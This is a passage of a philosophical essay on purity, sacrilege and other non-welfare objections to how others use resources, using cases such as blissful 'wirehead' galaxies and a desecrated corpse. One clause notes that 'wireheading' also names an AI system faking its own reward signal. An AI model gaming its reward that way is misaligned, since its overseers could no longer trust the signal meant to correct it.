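# Purity, sacrilege and other non-welfare objections to how others use resources

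## Four kinds of objection to what other people do with their resources

People who raise a purity objection consider a practice degrading, defiling or sacrilegious, and would object even if it neither harmed nor wronged anyone. Familiar examples concern corpses, sex, food and holy things. Such objections can also arise when people who disagree about morality divide resources among themselves, which raises the question of how far one group's revulsion should limit what another group does with its share.

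Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy and have to decide what to fill it with. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run future, uses this case to discuss how the owners might cooperate. One option it mentions is "hedonium", matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible. Now suppose the owners hold different moral views. One group fills its resource share (the part of the available resources that the holders of one moral view control) with minds that feel intense, unbroken bliss and do nothing else. None of these minds will ever suffer, and none would want to be otherwise. Another group, millions of light years away, regards this as an abomination. Its members want the practice not to exist, though they have no use for those galaxies and do not ask for them.

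### Wireheading, uploading and minds designed to serve

The blissful minds in this case are wireheads. Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating or redesigning a mind directly, without the activities that normally cause pleasure. The name comes from experiments with electrodes. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the psychologist James Olds (1956) described rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains with electricity. They pressed it 1,920 times an hour, according to The Next Web (2021), and ignored their other needs. Neuroscientists have since questioned whether the rats enjoyed it, because the current may have caused craving without any pleasure. The philosophical cases, by contrast, stipulate that the wireheads do feel the pleasure.

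Some definitions are broader. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Wireheading* also applies the word to any method that maximises a good feeling while failing to realise what we value, and it calls the result counterfeit. This builds the objection into the definition, which someone who thinks only pleasure matters would reject. Writers on AI, including the essayist Brian Tomasik, also use the word for a system that fakes its own reward signal, which is a separate subject.

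Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer or other artificial medium. In the usual proposal, a machine would scan a brain in enough detail for software to reproduce what it does. Some writers welcome the prospect. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* lists it among the ways people might adapt to a world shaped by AI. An objector might doubt that the upload would be the same person, or that it would feel anything. Another might accept that it would be the same person and have feelings, but still think it wrong for a human being to leave the human body.

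A servile designed mind is a being with moral status whose makers designed it to want to serve others and to be able to enjoy doing so. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Stephen Petersen (2007) imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm, and that comes to your home hoping to do the washing. Petersen thinks that building it could be permissible. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) disagrees, even if the servants are happy, could leave at any time, never have to do anything immoral, and had no earlier desires that were overwritten. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry most about an extreme version, an AI with human-level moral standing that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators.

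### Four complaints and a test for telling them apart

Someone who calls the blissful galaxies an abomination may mean that the wireheads in them are badly off, because they are missing nearly everything that makes a life worth having. An objection that a practice makes some being's life go worse is welfare-based. The objector may instead mean that somebody violated the wireheads' rights, for instance by fixing their desires in advance. This objection is rights-based, and it can hold even if the wireheads' lives go very well. Both objections are made on behalf of the wireheads.

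The objectors may also be complaining about their own distress, because it sickens them to know that such places exist. In principle, keeping them ignorant would resolve this complaint. Or they may mean that the practice is degrading in itself, whether or not anyone suffers from it or hears of it. Only this last complaint is a purity objection. People who make it are usually distressed too, because they think the practice is degrading, but the two complaints call for different remedies.

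Philosophers of law sort the reasons for criminal prohibitions in much the same way. Joel Feinberg, whose four volumes on the subject shaped the later debate, distinguished harm to others, offence to others, and "legal moralism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his definition of legal moralism, the view that the state may legitimately prohibit conduct because it is inherently immoral, even if it causes neither harm nor offence to anyone. The legal debate is about when the state may use force. People can object to what happens in someone else's galaxy without demanding force, but their reasons fall into the same categories.

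We can find out which kind of objection someone is making by ruling out the others one at a time. We ask whether they would still object if everyone involved flourished, then if the practice also respected all of those people's rights, and then if no objector would ever learn of it. Someone who would still object under all three suppositions has a purity objection. The suppositions do not have to be realistic. If an objector answers that wireheads could never really flourish, the objection is at least partly about welfare.

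In 2003, staff at an English hospital found the body of a Muslim woman, Habiba Mohammed, in the morgue, covered with rashers of bacon. The police reportedly told her family that they could not tie the act to any particular crime. They arrested two morgue workers on suspicion of causing a public nuisance, but no prosecution followed. The legal scholar Imogen Jones uses the case in *A Grave Offence* (2017) to show how little law in England and Wales covers the private desecration of a corpse. The offence of outraging public decency, for example, requires an act in a public place with at least two people present who could have seen it.

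In an entirely private version of the case, a morgue attendant, alone at night, mutilates a woman's body and seals the coffin, and the body is cremated in the morning.

As Jones says, a corpse has no interests, so the woman's corpse is not worse off. The living woman might have been worse off if she had cared what would become of her body, so suppose that she lived happily and never thought about it.

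The attendant may have wronged her by breaking a promise or by using what was not his to use. To rule this out, suppose that she once signed a paper allowing him to do as he liked, that he made no promises to anybody, and that no relative has a claim over the remains. The assumption of secrecy does not rule it out, because an act can wrong someone who never learns of it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2006) gives the example of a friend who knows your most embarrassing secret and has a weighty reason not to tell others, even when you could never find out.

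Last, suppose that the family never learns what the attendant did, so nobody living suffers from it. Jones appeals to such suffering, where it goes well beyond ordinary grief, to justify making desecration a crime. But the criminal law sets general standards and may forbid acts that merely risk harm, so on this argument the case for an offence remains even if one act stays secret. Jones also holds that it is morally wrong, independently of any harm, to fail to treat a corpse with the respect it deserves as the symbol of a once-living person. The wrong lies in the disrespect, since a pathologist may cut in the same way and do nothing wrong.

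Whether what remains is a purity objection depends on who or what is owed the respect. If the attendant owes it to the woman, her signature should have settled the matter, and the complaint was about rights all along. Someone who reads the signed paper and still condemns the attendant has a purity objection, because they seem to think that the body itself, or what it stands for, has a claim to decent treatment that she could not sign away.

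### Why the answer depends on the theory of welfare

The supposition that everyone flourishes is less simple than it looks, because philosophers disagree about what flourishing is. Welfare is how well a being's life goes *for that being*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A purity objector similarly claims that something can be bad without being bad for anyone. Welfarists, who hold that welfare is the only value, have to deny this, so they can give a purity objection no independent weight.

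Since Derek Parfit's work in 1984, philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that even a pleasant life is poorer without them. This division leaves out some views, including one mentioned in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, on which you are well off if you find your life satisfying and are not fundamentally mistaken about it.

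Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard case for telling the three apart. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. If this feels the same as the real thing, a hedonist has to count it as just as good for you. Many people judge it worse. A desire theorist can explain why, because you wanted to write a novel and have not written one. An objective list theorist who counts achievement and friendship as goods can say that you lack them, whatever you wanted.

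Whether the blissful galaxies are bad for the wireheads in them depends on the theory of welfare. On hedonism, the wireheads could hardly be better off, so a hedonist who recoils from them cannot be doing so for their sake. On desire theories, the answer depends on what the wirehead wants. A novelist whom someone wires up against her plans has lost a great deal, while a mind that has only ever wanted bliss has everything it wants. On an objective list theory, that same mind lacks almost everything on the list, so the charge that its life is empty and debased is a claim about its welfare. Welfare and non-welfare objections overlap most for perfectionists, who think that things are good for us because they perfect human nature. For them, "this degrades human nature" and "this is bad for the one who does it" are nearly the same claim.

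So two people can condemn wireheading in the same words but have different kinds of objection. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone with an objective-list theory might think this future had lost almost everything of value. Someone who thought that only conscious experience mattered might instead consider a future of friendship, striving and art wasteful, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

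The test therefore has to use the objector's own theory of welfare. For an objective-list theorist, stipulating that the wireheads feel wonderful is not enough, so we have to imagine minds that get their pleasure from direct stimulation and also have friends, learn things and finish difficult projects. If the objector then has no complaint, her objection was about welfare. If she still says that the stimulation defiles them, at least part of her objection was about something else.

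The corpse case shifts in the same way. As the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2025) points out in *Posthumous Harm*, two of the three families of welfare theory allow events after death to harm the person who died. His example is Zed, who wants to be cremated but is buried. On an unrestricted desire theory this is bad for Zed, even though he is dead; on hedonism it cannot be, because the dead have no experiences. The woman in the morgue avoids that sort of harm only because the example gave her no wishes about her body. On an objective list theory, she could still be harmed. Heathwood quotes Aristotle's remark that people think of honours and dishonours as good and evil for a dead man. If dishonour belongs on the list of bad things, the attendant has made her life go worse, whatever she wished or signed. Someone who believes this cannot grant that she both flourished and suffered the desecration,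 so the test cannot isolate a purity objection.

Desire theories also raise a problem about the objectors' own welfare. Suppose the objectors strongly want there to be no wireheads anywhere. If people are worse off whenever the world is not as they want it, then wireheads in distant galaxies make the objectors' lives go worse even if the objectors never hear of them. Secrecy prevents the objectors' distress but not this loss, so what looked like a purity objection becomes an objection based on harm to the objectors. Few desire theorists want to go that far. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, hoping for a cure, and never learning that the cure came. It is hard to believe that the cure made Parfit's own life go better. He suggested counting only desires about oneself or one's own life. Under that restriction, a desire about other people's galaxies does not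 count toward the objectors' welfare, and the purity objection is again separate from welfare-based ones.

### Weight, veto, and the difference between waste and loss

An objection that survives the test may have weight or a veto. It has weight if it counts against a practice but other considerations can outweigh it, and a veto if it blocks the practice regardless of any considerations in favor of the practice.

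According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal moralists generally claim only that an act's immorality is a reason to prohibit it, which other factors may defeat. Critics have sometimes written as if moralists thought immorality alone justified prohibition. H. L. A. Hart, for one, asked whether the immorality of an act was sufficient to justify punishing it. The judge Patrick Devlin, Hart's opponent in the 1960s, thought adultery wrong but wanted the criminal law to leave it alone. He also thought cruelty to animals wrong, and in that case he did not think liberty was a sufficient reason to allow it. Bales likewise concludes only that we have a reason against creating willing servants, which is decisive if all else is equal.

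An objection can have very little weight. According to *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of university teaching notes, Feinberg allowed that "free-floating" evils count for something, but not enough to outweigh personal autonomy. Even a weight that small could decide between two uses of a galaxy that were otherwise equally good.

In the case of the million owners, an objection with weight still allows the blissful galaxies if the reasons for them are strong enough, but an objection with a veto rules out every one of them, however many people want them. Voting can have the same effect even if nobody argues for a veto. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that a majority could ban things that it does not especially value but that a minority values highly.

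How much the objectors have at stake depends on whether they see the other group's share of resources as a waste or as a loss. A wasted galaxy is equivalent to an empty one, while a galaxy that counts as a loss is worse than an empty one. Suppose two groups each hold half the galaxies, and the first group scores each of its own at +1. If it scores each of the other group's galaxies at 0, the total is half of what it could have been. If it scores them at −1, they cancel out the value of its own galaxies and the total is zero. At −2 the total is negative, and the first group would think it better if nobody had settled any galaxies.

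Not every serious flaw is a loss in this sense. Forethought offers a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If any factor is near zero, so is the product. (With five independent factors spread evenly over that range, the average product is only about 0.03.) But the product is never negative, so on this model a world of happy engineered drones can be worthless but not worse than nothing. People who call something an abomination generally mean that it is worse than nothing, as they think a desecrated shrine is worse than bare ground.

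Some ways of adding up value make a tiny loss enormous. Suppose the value of the future can't rise above 1 or fall below −1. Let *v* be the function that turns an amount of good or bad things into value between those limits, with *v*(0) = 0. We could subtract the bad things from the good and apply the function to what is left, *v*(*g* − *b*), or apply it to each separately and then add, *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). Assume that a happy civilisation around a single star already has a value of ½, and that civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach, with one star's worth of resources going to something bad. If we subtract first, the bad star barely changes the total, and the future is worth almost exactly 1. If we count separately, the good things are worth almost 1 and the bad star is worth −½, so the future is worth about half of what it might have been.

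Forethought treats separate counting as the more natural method. Subtracting first also has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of horrors were exactly balanced by good things elsewhere, adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly have lives of suffering in mind as the bad things, so a purity objector would have to argue that blissful wireheads also count as bad. If they do, and the objector counts separately, one offending star system among 10²² destroys about half the value of the future. No improvement to the objector's own share can make up for this, because the value of the good things is already at its upper limit.

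## The view that some practices are degrading even if nobody is worse off

An objector who scores someone else's blissful galaxy at −1 assumes that a practice can be bad without being bad for anyone. Several philosophers and theologians have defended that assumption, most of them while writing about other topics, such as abortion, cloning, beauty or equality. They disagree about what makes such a practice bad.

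### Derivative and detached objections

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two objections to abortion to explain why people quarrel so bitterly about it. Some opponents believe that a fetus is a person with a right not to be killed. Dworkin called their objection derivative, because it derives from the rights and interests of the fetus. Others believe that human life is sacred and that abortion insults this value, whether or not a fetus has interests. He called their objection detached. The distinction also applies to euthanasia. Many people think it wrong to kill a patient in pain that no doctor can relieve, even when death may be the best thing for him.

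Dworkin thought that most people's objections to abortion were detached, whatever they said about personhood. As evidence, he cited the exceptions that opponents of abortion commonly make. Many would allow it after a rape, though a fetus conceived in rape is as innocent as any other and would have the same right to life. Supporters of legal abortion also call abortion a grave decision and would be shocked by a woman who had one to save a holiday booking, which is puzzling if they think a fetus has no moral standing. Kate Greasley, in *Prenatal Personhood and Life's Intrinsic Value*, argues that Dworkin misread the dispute and that the two sides are arguing about whether a fetus is a person. If she is right, fewer people hold detached objections than Dworkin supposed, but the distinction still holds.

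It can be hard to tell from people's words which kind of view they hold. A review of the book in the London Review of Books opens with conservationists who say that redwoods have rights. They may only mean that there are reasons to spare the trees that don't depend on what anyone gains or loses by felling them.

Dworkin held that a life is sacred because of the creative investment in it. Nature (or God) invests in every human organism, including an embryo. Parents, teachers and culture then invest in the child, who later makes a life of her own through her choices. An early death wastes these investments. Dworkin called this waste "frustration" and used it to explain why most people find an adolescent's death worse than a baby's, even though the baby loses more years. The adolescent's death defeats the plans she has made and the attachments she has formed.

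So we can hold life sacred without wanting as much of it as possible. He wrote that we value human life but "do not treat it as incrementally good". Nobody mourns the children whom contraception prevented, because nobody had invested anything in them. Someone with a detached objection to wireheading wants people not to desecrate what already exists, and may therefore have no wish to fill the galaxies with anything else.

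The same account explains how people who agree that life is sacred can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose doctors find that a fetus has deformities so severe that the child would live briefly and in great difficulty. Those who give most weight to nature's investment think an abortion would disrespect life by wasting a miracle. Those who give more weight to the human investment think it more disrespectful to let the child and its parents put love and effort into a life that is bound to fail.

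A practice that interrupts nothing is harder to describe as a waste. A novelist who gives up a half-written book and a marriage for a pleasure-giving electrode has frustrated a great deal. A mind newly built for bliss had no ambitions to lose, so an objector who relied on Dworkin would have to find the insult elsewhere, perhaps in how its makers used their own powers. Dworkin might not have encouraged this objection, since he said he was describing convictions about the sacred, not recommending them, and he allowed that they might all be "inconsistent superstitions", as sceptics believe.

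### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Many philosophers go back to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) for an argument that values of this kind exist. In its chapter *Hedonism*, Moore quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who was confident that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore replied that he did think it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is the most beautiful they can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and the other is the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and he thought we ought to do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

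Sidgwick had made a universal claim, so a single exception was enough to refute it. Moore added that if beauty has value where nobody can enjoy it, it also adds value to a world where people enjoy it, beyond the value of their enjoyment.

Moore thought, though, that unseen ugliness counts only slightly against an action and can't rule it out. Any choice we are likely to face affects conscious beings, and he thought some of those effects always matter more than mere beauty.

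Moore's example has a weakness that matters especially for purity objections. He tells us to fill the ugly world with whatever disgusts us most, but we can hardly do so without picturing it, which makes us the spectators he has excluded. Our preference may be only a reaction to that picture. Moore himself later retreated, and in *Ethics* (1912) he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some consciousness. A galaxy of blissful wireheads is also not much like a heap of filth, since the wireheads are enjoying themselves. A reader who agrees with Moore about the two worlds still needs a reason to compare the wireheads' galaxy to the ugly one.

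### Temkin's attack on the slogan

People usually reply to a purity objector by asking how a practice can be bad if it is bad for nobody. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, calls the principle behind this question "the Slogan", which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

Temkin encountered the Slogan in arguments about equality. If half the people in the world were blind, blinding the rest would make it more equal. Those who value equality for its own sake must say that this would improve the world in one respect, even if it would be terrible overall. Most people find this view abominable, and ask how blinding people could be an improvement of any kind when it helps no one. Temkin accepts that the question is powerful, but he thinks people who ask it are relying on the Slogan,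 which he considers false.

One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit. A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or it can wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children are born, from different sperm and eggs. The children born under the wasteful policy have poorer lives than the other children would have had, but their lives are worth living, and they would not have existed under the other policy. So the wasteful policy makes nobody worse off, yet most people think it is the worse policy. Some defenders of the Slogan have replied that it can be amended to handle such cases.

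Temkin's other counterexample does not depend on who comes into existence. He imagines two afterlives. In the first, saints and sinners get what they deserve. In the second, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the most evil murderers fare better than the kindest saints. Anyone who sees something regrettable about the second afterlife must reject the Slogan.

He thinks it appeals to people because they confuse what is good for a person with what makes an outcome good. A hedonist about what is good for a person could still think that justice makes an outcome better. In another example, from Temkin, Jean has a strong desire that certain graves be well tended and a weak desire for some sun-tan oil. If Liz can satisfy only one of these desires, and owes Jean neither, it seems better that she see to the graves, even though this would hardly add to Jean's own welfare, as with the stranger's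 cure in Parfit's example.

One could rescue the Slogan by expanding the list of what is good or bad for people, for example by saying that injustice is always bad for somebody, whether or not anyone feels it. But then, as Temkin points out, nobody can use the Slogan to dismiss an ideal, because the ideal's supporters can always add it to the list. A purity objector could likewise say that degradation is bad for the person degraded. She would then escape the Slogan, but her objection would be about welfare.

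*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (*Utilitas*, 2005) defends the Slogan and denies that accepting it means giving up freedom, rights, autonomy or virtue. The case of the saints and sinners seems to me harder to answer, though someone who doesn't care about desert can accept the second afterlife.

Even if Temkin is right that something can be bad when nobody is worse off, it takes a further argument to show that degradation is bad. The ideals he defends, equality and desert, concern how people stand relative to one another and what they have done. The best-known argument that degradation is bad starts from what people feel.

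### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

In 1997 British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argued that nobody should ever clone a human being.

He began with the words people were using about the prospect, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". He granted that "revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, "though, one must add, not always for the better". But in crucial cases he took repugnance to be "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples were father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He said that no argument fully accounts for the horror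 of these things, and that nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason. In his view, we are more inclined to suspect someone who says that the only thing wrong with incest is the genetic risk.

Kass put cloning in the same class. He thought it a "pollution and perversion" of human begetting, and he treated widespread horror as prima facie evidence of a violation. He therefore put the burden of argument on those who wanted to dismiss the horror as timidity or superstition. He then called for a ban, international if possible.

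The list supports him less than it seems to, because rape and murder have victims, and anyone can explain why they are wrong, even if words fall short of the horror. Only the cases without an obvious victim suggest that revulsion can reveal something that arguments about harm and rights leave out.

Kass also did not separate two claims about repugnance: that it reveals wrongs unrelated to harm, and that it is a sign of harms we cannot yet put into words. Most of his detailed objections to cloning fit the second claim. He feared deformities, a child's confusion at being her mother's twin, and parents who would expect the copy to live up to the original. These objections concern harm to the child, and would not apply if clones were happy, healthy and independent. He made the first claim when he said that turning procreation into manufacture is dehumanising "no matter how good the product".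 He also attacked a presidential commission for opposing cloning only while it was unsafe, because its members would have no agreed reason to oppose it once the technique improved.

The first claim requires an account of what cloning violates, and Kass looked for one in the natural way of having children. A friend asked him whether, if human beings had always reproduced asexually and somebody had just invented sex, he would defend the old way because it was natural. Kass replied that there could have been no human life without sex, since only sexual animals reach out to others with desire. If this is true, we have reason to value sexual reproduction for the love and sociability that came with it, but a cloned child could share in both.

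### Dignity that nobody can sign away

The Catholic Church has a fuller account of what a degrading practice violates, based on human dignity rather than a feeling. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's doctrinal office teaches that every human being has infinite dignity simply by existing. It distinguishes several senses of dignity to explain how people can be degraded even though they never lose the dignity that comes with being human. They can act in ways unworthy of it, and others can treat them as though they lacked it. The office holds that surrogate motherhood violates the woman's dignity even if she chooses it freely.

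*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which the same office wrote with the Vatican's department for culture and education, applies this to artificial intelligence. It holds that a person's worth comes from being created by God, so no skill or achievement can add to it. It also warns against making an idol of AI, arguing that people who did so would really be worshipping themselves.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) addresses plans to remake human beings. The commission is a body of theologians under the Vatican's doctrinal office, and Pope Leo XIV approved the text's publication. The text describes dignity as a gift, which "is not something we have constructed or acquired". It calls the transhumanist hope of defeating death by technology "both naive and arrogant". It says that posthumanists, who question whether any human form is worth preserving, start from "a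 radical devaluation of the human". Courtney Mares (2026), reporting on the text for OSV News, highlighted its warning that people who trust machines totally risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God", which would be sacrilege in the strict sense.

Some of the commission's concerns are about welfare. It worries that markets will shape the new technologies at the expense of people with few opportunities, and it believes that human beings find fulfilment only in God, so those who seek it in endless life miss what is best for them. But the idea of a gift supports an objection that doesn't depend on welfare. If my dignity is a gift from someone else, my consent may not be enough to release others from respecting it.

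This complicates the test for purity objections. It seemed that if the morgue attendant owed respect to the woman, her signature should have settled the matter. A Catholic can answer that she had no power to sign such a thing away. The objection would then be based on a right that its holder cannot waive. If the complaint is that sacrilege wrongs God, it is also made on behalf of someone, though it is hardly about God's welfare. Sidgwick observed, in the passage that Moore quotes, that theologians generally recoil from the idea that our praise makes God's existence better, and they would presumably recoil from the idea that our insults make it worse. However we classify these objections, people outside the faith have no reason of their own to accept the religious premises.

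The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the idea of dignity in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), after the President's Council on Bioethics, first chaired by Kass, had published 555 pages on it. Pinker argued that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, and that people readily give it up for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy. This is a fair point about dignity as composure or standing, but it does not apply to dignity in the Vatican's sense, which a patient keeps in full during the procedure.

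### The record of repugnance

The main criticism of Kass is that people have felt the same revulsion at innocent things. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum develops it in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). Drawing on psychological research, she argues that disgust is fundamentally a fear of contamination by things that remind us that we are animals and will rot. She says people then project the qualities of those things, such as sliminess and stench, onto groups they want to keep at a distance, including Jews, women, gay men and the lowest castes in India. She contrasts disgust with indignation, which involves the thought that somebody has been wronged, and other people can examine whether that thought is true. She concludes that disgust is never a good enough reason to make an act a crime, though the law may protect people from the stench of a neighbour's sewage.

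Attitudes to interracial marriage are the most damaging example. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of it in 1958, 20 per cent in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the laws against it, and 94 per cent in 2021. In 1965 a Virginia judge upheld the conviction of one couple, Richard and Mildred Loving, writing that God put the races on separate continents and did not mean them to mix. Some of those who disapproved of such marriages will have had reasons other than disgust. But the judge's reason was a purity objection, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate about repugnance would now defend it.

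In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a less clear case. In 1972 Kass argued that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. By the time he wrote about cloning, more than 200 American clinics offered assisted reproduction. But the public was never as hostile to IVF as critics of repugnance sometimes imply. In August 1978, weeks after the birth of the first IVF baby, Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans in favour and 28 per cent against. In 2024, in response to a different question, 82 per cent called IVF morally acceptable. The Catholic Church still condemns it, and Kass still saw it as the first step towards manufacturing children. Someone who agrees with them will think the polls show people getting used to something wrong.

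The record affects how much weight we should give revulsion as evidence. Suppose people recoil from 80 per cent of the practices that are really wrong and from 40 per cent of those that are innocent. Then their revulsion at a new practice doubles the odds that it is wrong. If they recoil from both kinds equally often, we learn nothing. Nussbaum's examples suggest that people recoil from a high percentage of innocent practices, but we cannot estimate that percentage from her examples. Critics collect the revulsions that people have abandoned, and nobody counts the ones that everyone still shares, such as revulsion at cannibalism.

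Defenders of repugnance reply that revulsion has sometimes proved correct, and their best example is slavery. In 1791 the English pamphleteer William Fox urged readers to give up West Indian sugar, reckoning that they consumed two ounces of human flesh with every pound. Many thousands of families stopped buying it. Fox used the language of defilement, and he was right about slavery. But slavery had millions of victims, so the case supports only the weaker of Kass's two claims, that repugnance can alert us to harms and injustices. Supporting the stronger claim would require a case where revulsion proved correct although there was no victim, and it is unclear what could prove it correct.

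The other reply is that judgments about welfare have been just as unreliable. In 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun defended slavery as a "positive good" for the enslaved as well as for their owners. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. These errors were at least as bad as any that disgust has produced, but people could correct them with evidence about those affected. Researchers measured stress hormones in newborns during surgery, and enslaved people could describe how they fared. People revise purity judgments too, but usually by rethinking what a practice means. The Catholic Church forbade cremation for decades as an affront to belief in the resurrection, then decided in 1963 that a Catholic could choose cremation without denying that belief.

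So the poor record of disgust counts most heavily against Kass, who relied on that feeling to meet the burden of proof. It counts less against Dworkin's detached values or the Vatican's account of dignity, since someone could hold either without feeling any disgust. The problem with those two views is that they can't be checked in a way outsiders would accept.

### From "this is bad" to "others may be stopped"

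Even if the blissful galaxies are degrading, it does not follow that anyone may prevent them. Kass moved from degradation to prohibition in a few lines. He pointed to the majority who shared his horror, and he supported a ban while admitting that it might "eventually be shown to have been a mistake". Legal moralism would supply the missing premise, that degradation is a reason to prevent a practice, but other reasons can defeat this one.

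Dworkin took detached values seriously but thought that they could not justify a ban on abortion. He accepted that governments may protect such values in other ways, such as taxing people to support museums and forbidding owners to tear down historic buildings. A ban on abortion differs, he argued, partly because the woman it stops loses control of her own body and perhaps of the rest of her life. It also forces her to act against her own view of the sacred. A developer who has to spare a rare frog loses only money, since nobody believes that respect for a species requires its extinction, but a woman who believes that respect for life requires an abortion has to do what she thinks is wrong. He also thought that the state should tolerate beliefs about why life matters as it tolerates religions, since those beliefs are religious in character even when atheists hold them.

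He also distinguished two goals a government might have in protecting something sacred. It might want citizens to treat the decision as a grave one and think it through, or it might want them to decide as the majority would. The more it insists on the second goal, the less citizens have left to think through.

People who want to stop the blissful galaxies face the same questions. They have to show that the degradation is bad enough to justify the loss to those who want the galaxies and to the minds that would have lived there. They must also explain why their understanding of the sacred should bind people who have another, including builders who may sincerely believe that nothing honours a mind more than making it happy.

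The objectors can also point out, as Dworkin conceded, that it is harder to keep up a taboo, and to raise children to feel its force, in a community where others break it openly. But that is a complaint about their own lives and families, which makes the objection derivative. They can raise it only against people whose conduct they and their children would come to know about.

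## The view that only harm or wrong to someone justifies restraint

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a community may coerce one of its members, whether by law or by public opinion, only "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. Under it, neither a person's own good nor other people's conviction that he is behaving wickedly justifies coercion, though others may argue with him, plead with him or avoid him. Harm is necessary for interference but not always sufficient. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but they have no right to stop him.

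If Mill is right, someone who thinks the blissful galaxies degrading may say so but may not prevent them. She might reply that they do harm her, because the thought of them outrages her. Mill discussed a similar reply from a religious bigot, who complains that other people disregard his feelings by persisting in worship he finds abominable. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

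Mill compared a person offended by someone else's opinions or tastes to a thief who wants a purse. We ignore the thief's desire, however strong, because the purse belongs to someone else, and Mill thought a person's opinions and tastes belong to that person in the same way. Anyone who doubts this will find that the comparison assumes what it should prove. The comparison also helps less when people are still deciding who owns which galaxies, because an objector can ask for a division that gives nobody the right to make wireheads.

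Mill needed the claim more than most liberals do, because he was a utilitarian. If a million people suffer slightly at the thought of a thousand polygamists, a plain sum of pleasures and pains may favour suppressing polygamy. He could reply that free people do better in the long run. He also thought that majorities judge fairly well when their own interests are at stake, but are as likely to be wrong as right about conduct that affects only someone else. The polls on interracial marriage support this view. But these are claims about what usually happens, so an objector can say that her case is an exception.

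Mill's argument about pork does not depend on such estimates. Suppose a country with a Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork. The practice revolts the majority, who sincerely believe that God forbids it. The ban is not religious persecution, since no religion requires its followers to eat pork. Mill thought that Christians could consistently object only on the ground that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes, and then they would have to stop enforcing their own revulsions. Otherwise they would be claiming that they may persecute others, but not be persecuted themselves, because they are right.

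Mill also discussed a case much like that of the distant galaxies. An English writer had proposed a campaign to civilise the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert and practised polygamy. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he thought outsiders could send missionaries, not demand its end just because it was "a scandal to persons some thousands of miles distant". He opposed interference only if the community did not attack others, dissatisfied members were free to leave, and those who suffered under its laws had not asked for help. Minds built to want nothing but bliss would meet the last two conditions worryingly easily, since they would never want to leave or ask for help, but this worry concerns the wireheads themselves rather than the offence to outsiders.

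### Devlin, Hart and the bonds of society

In 1957 a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended legalising sex between consenting men in private, on the ground that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, argued against this reasoning but took no position on the recommendation. He began by noting that, in English law, a murderer cannot defend himself by showing that his victim asked to die. If the law existed only to protect individuals, Devlin argued, the victim could waive its protection. Since the victim cannot, he concluded, murder must also be an offence against society, which depends on moral principles such as the sanctity of life.

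Devlin then argued that society has an interest in morals because people form a society by sharing ideas about how to live, and "the invisible bonds of common thought" hold it together. If the bonds loosen too far, the members drift apart. He concluded that a society may suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses treason, and that we cannot fix the limits of its power in advance in either case. One man who gets drunk at home every night may injure nobody else, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if half the population did the same.

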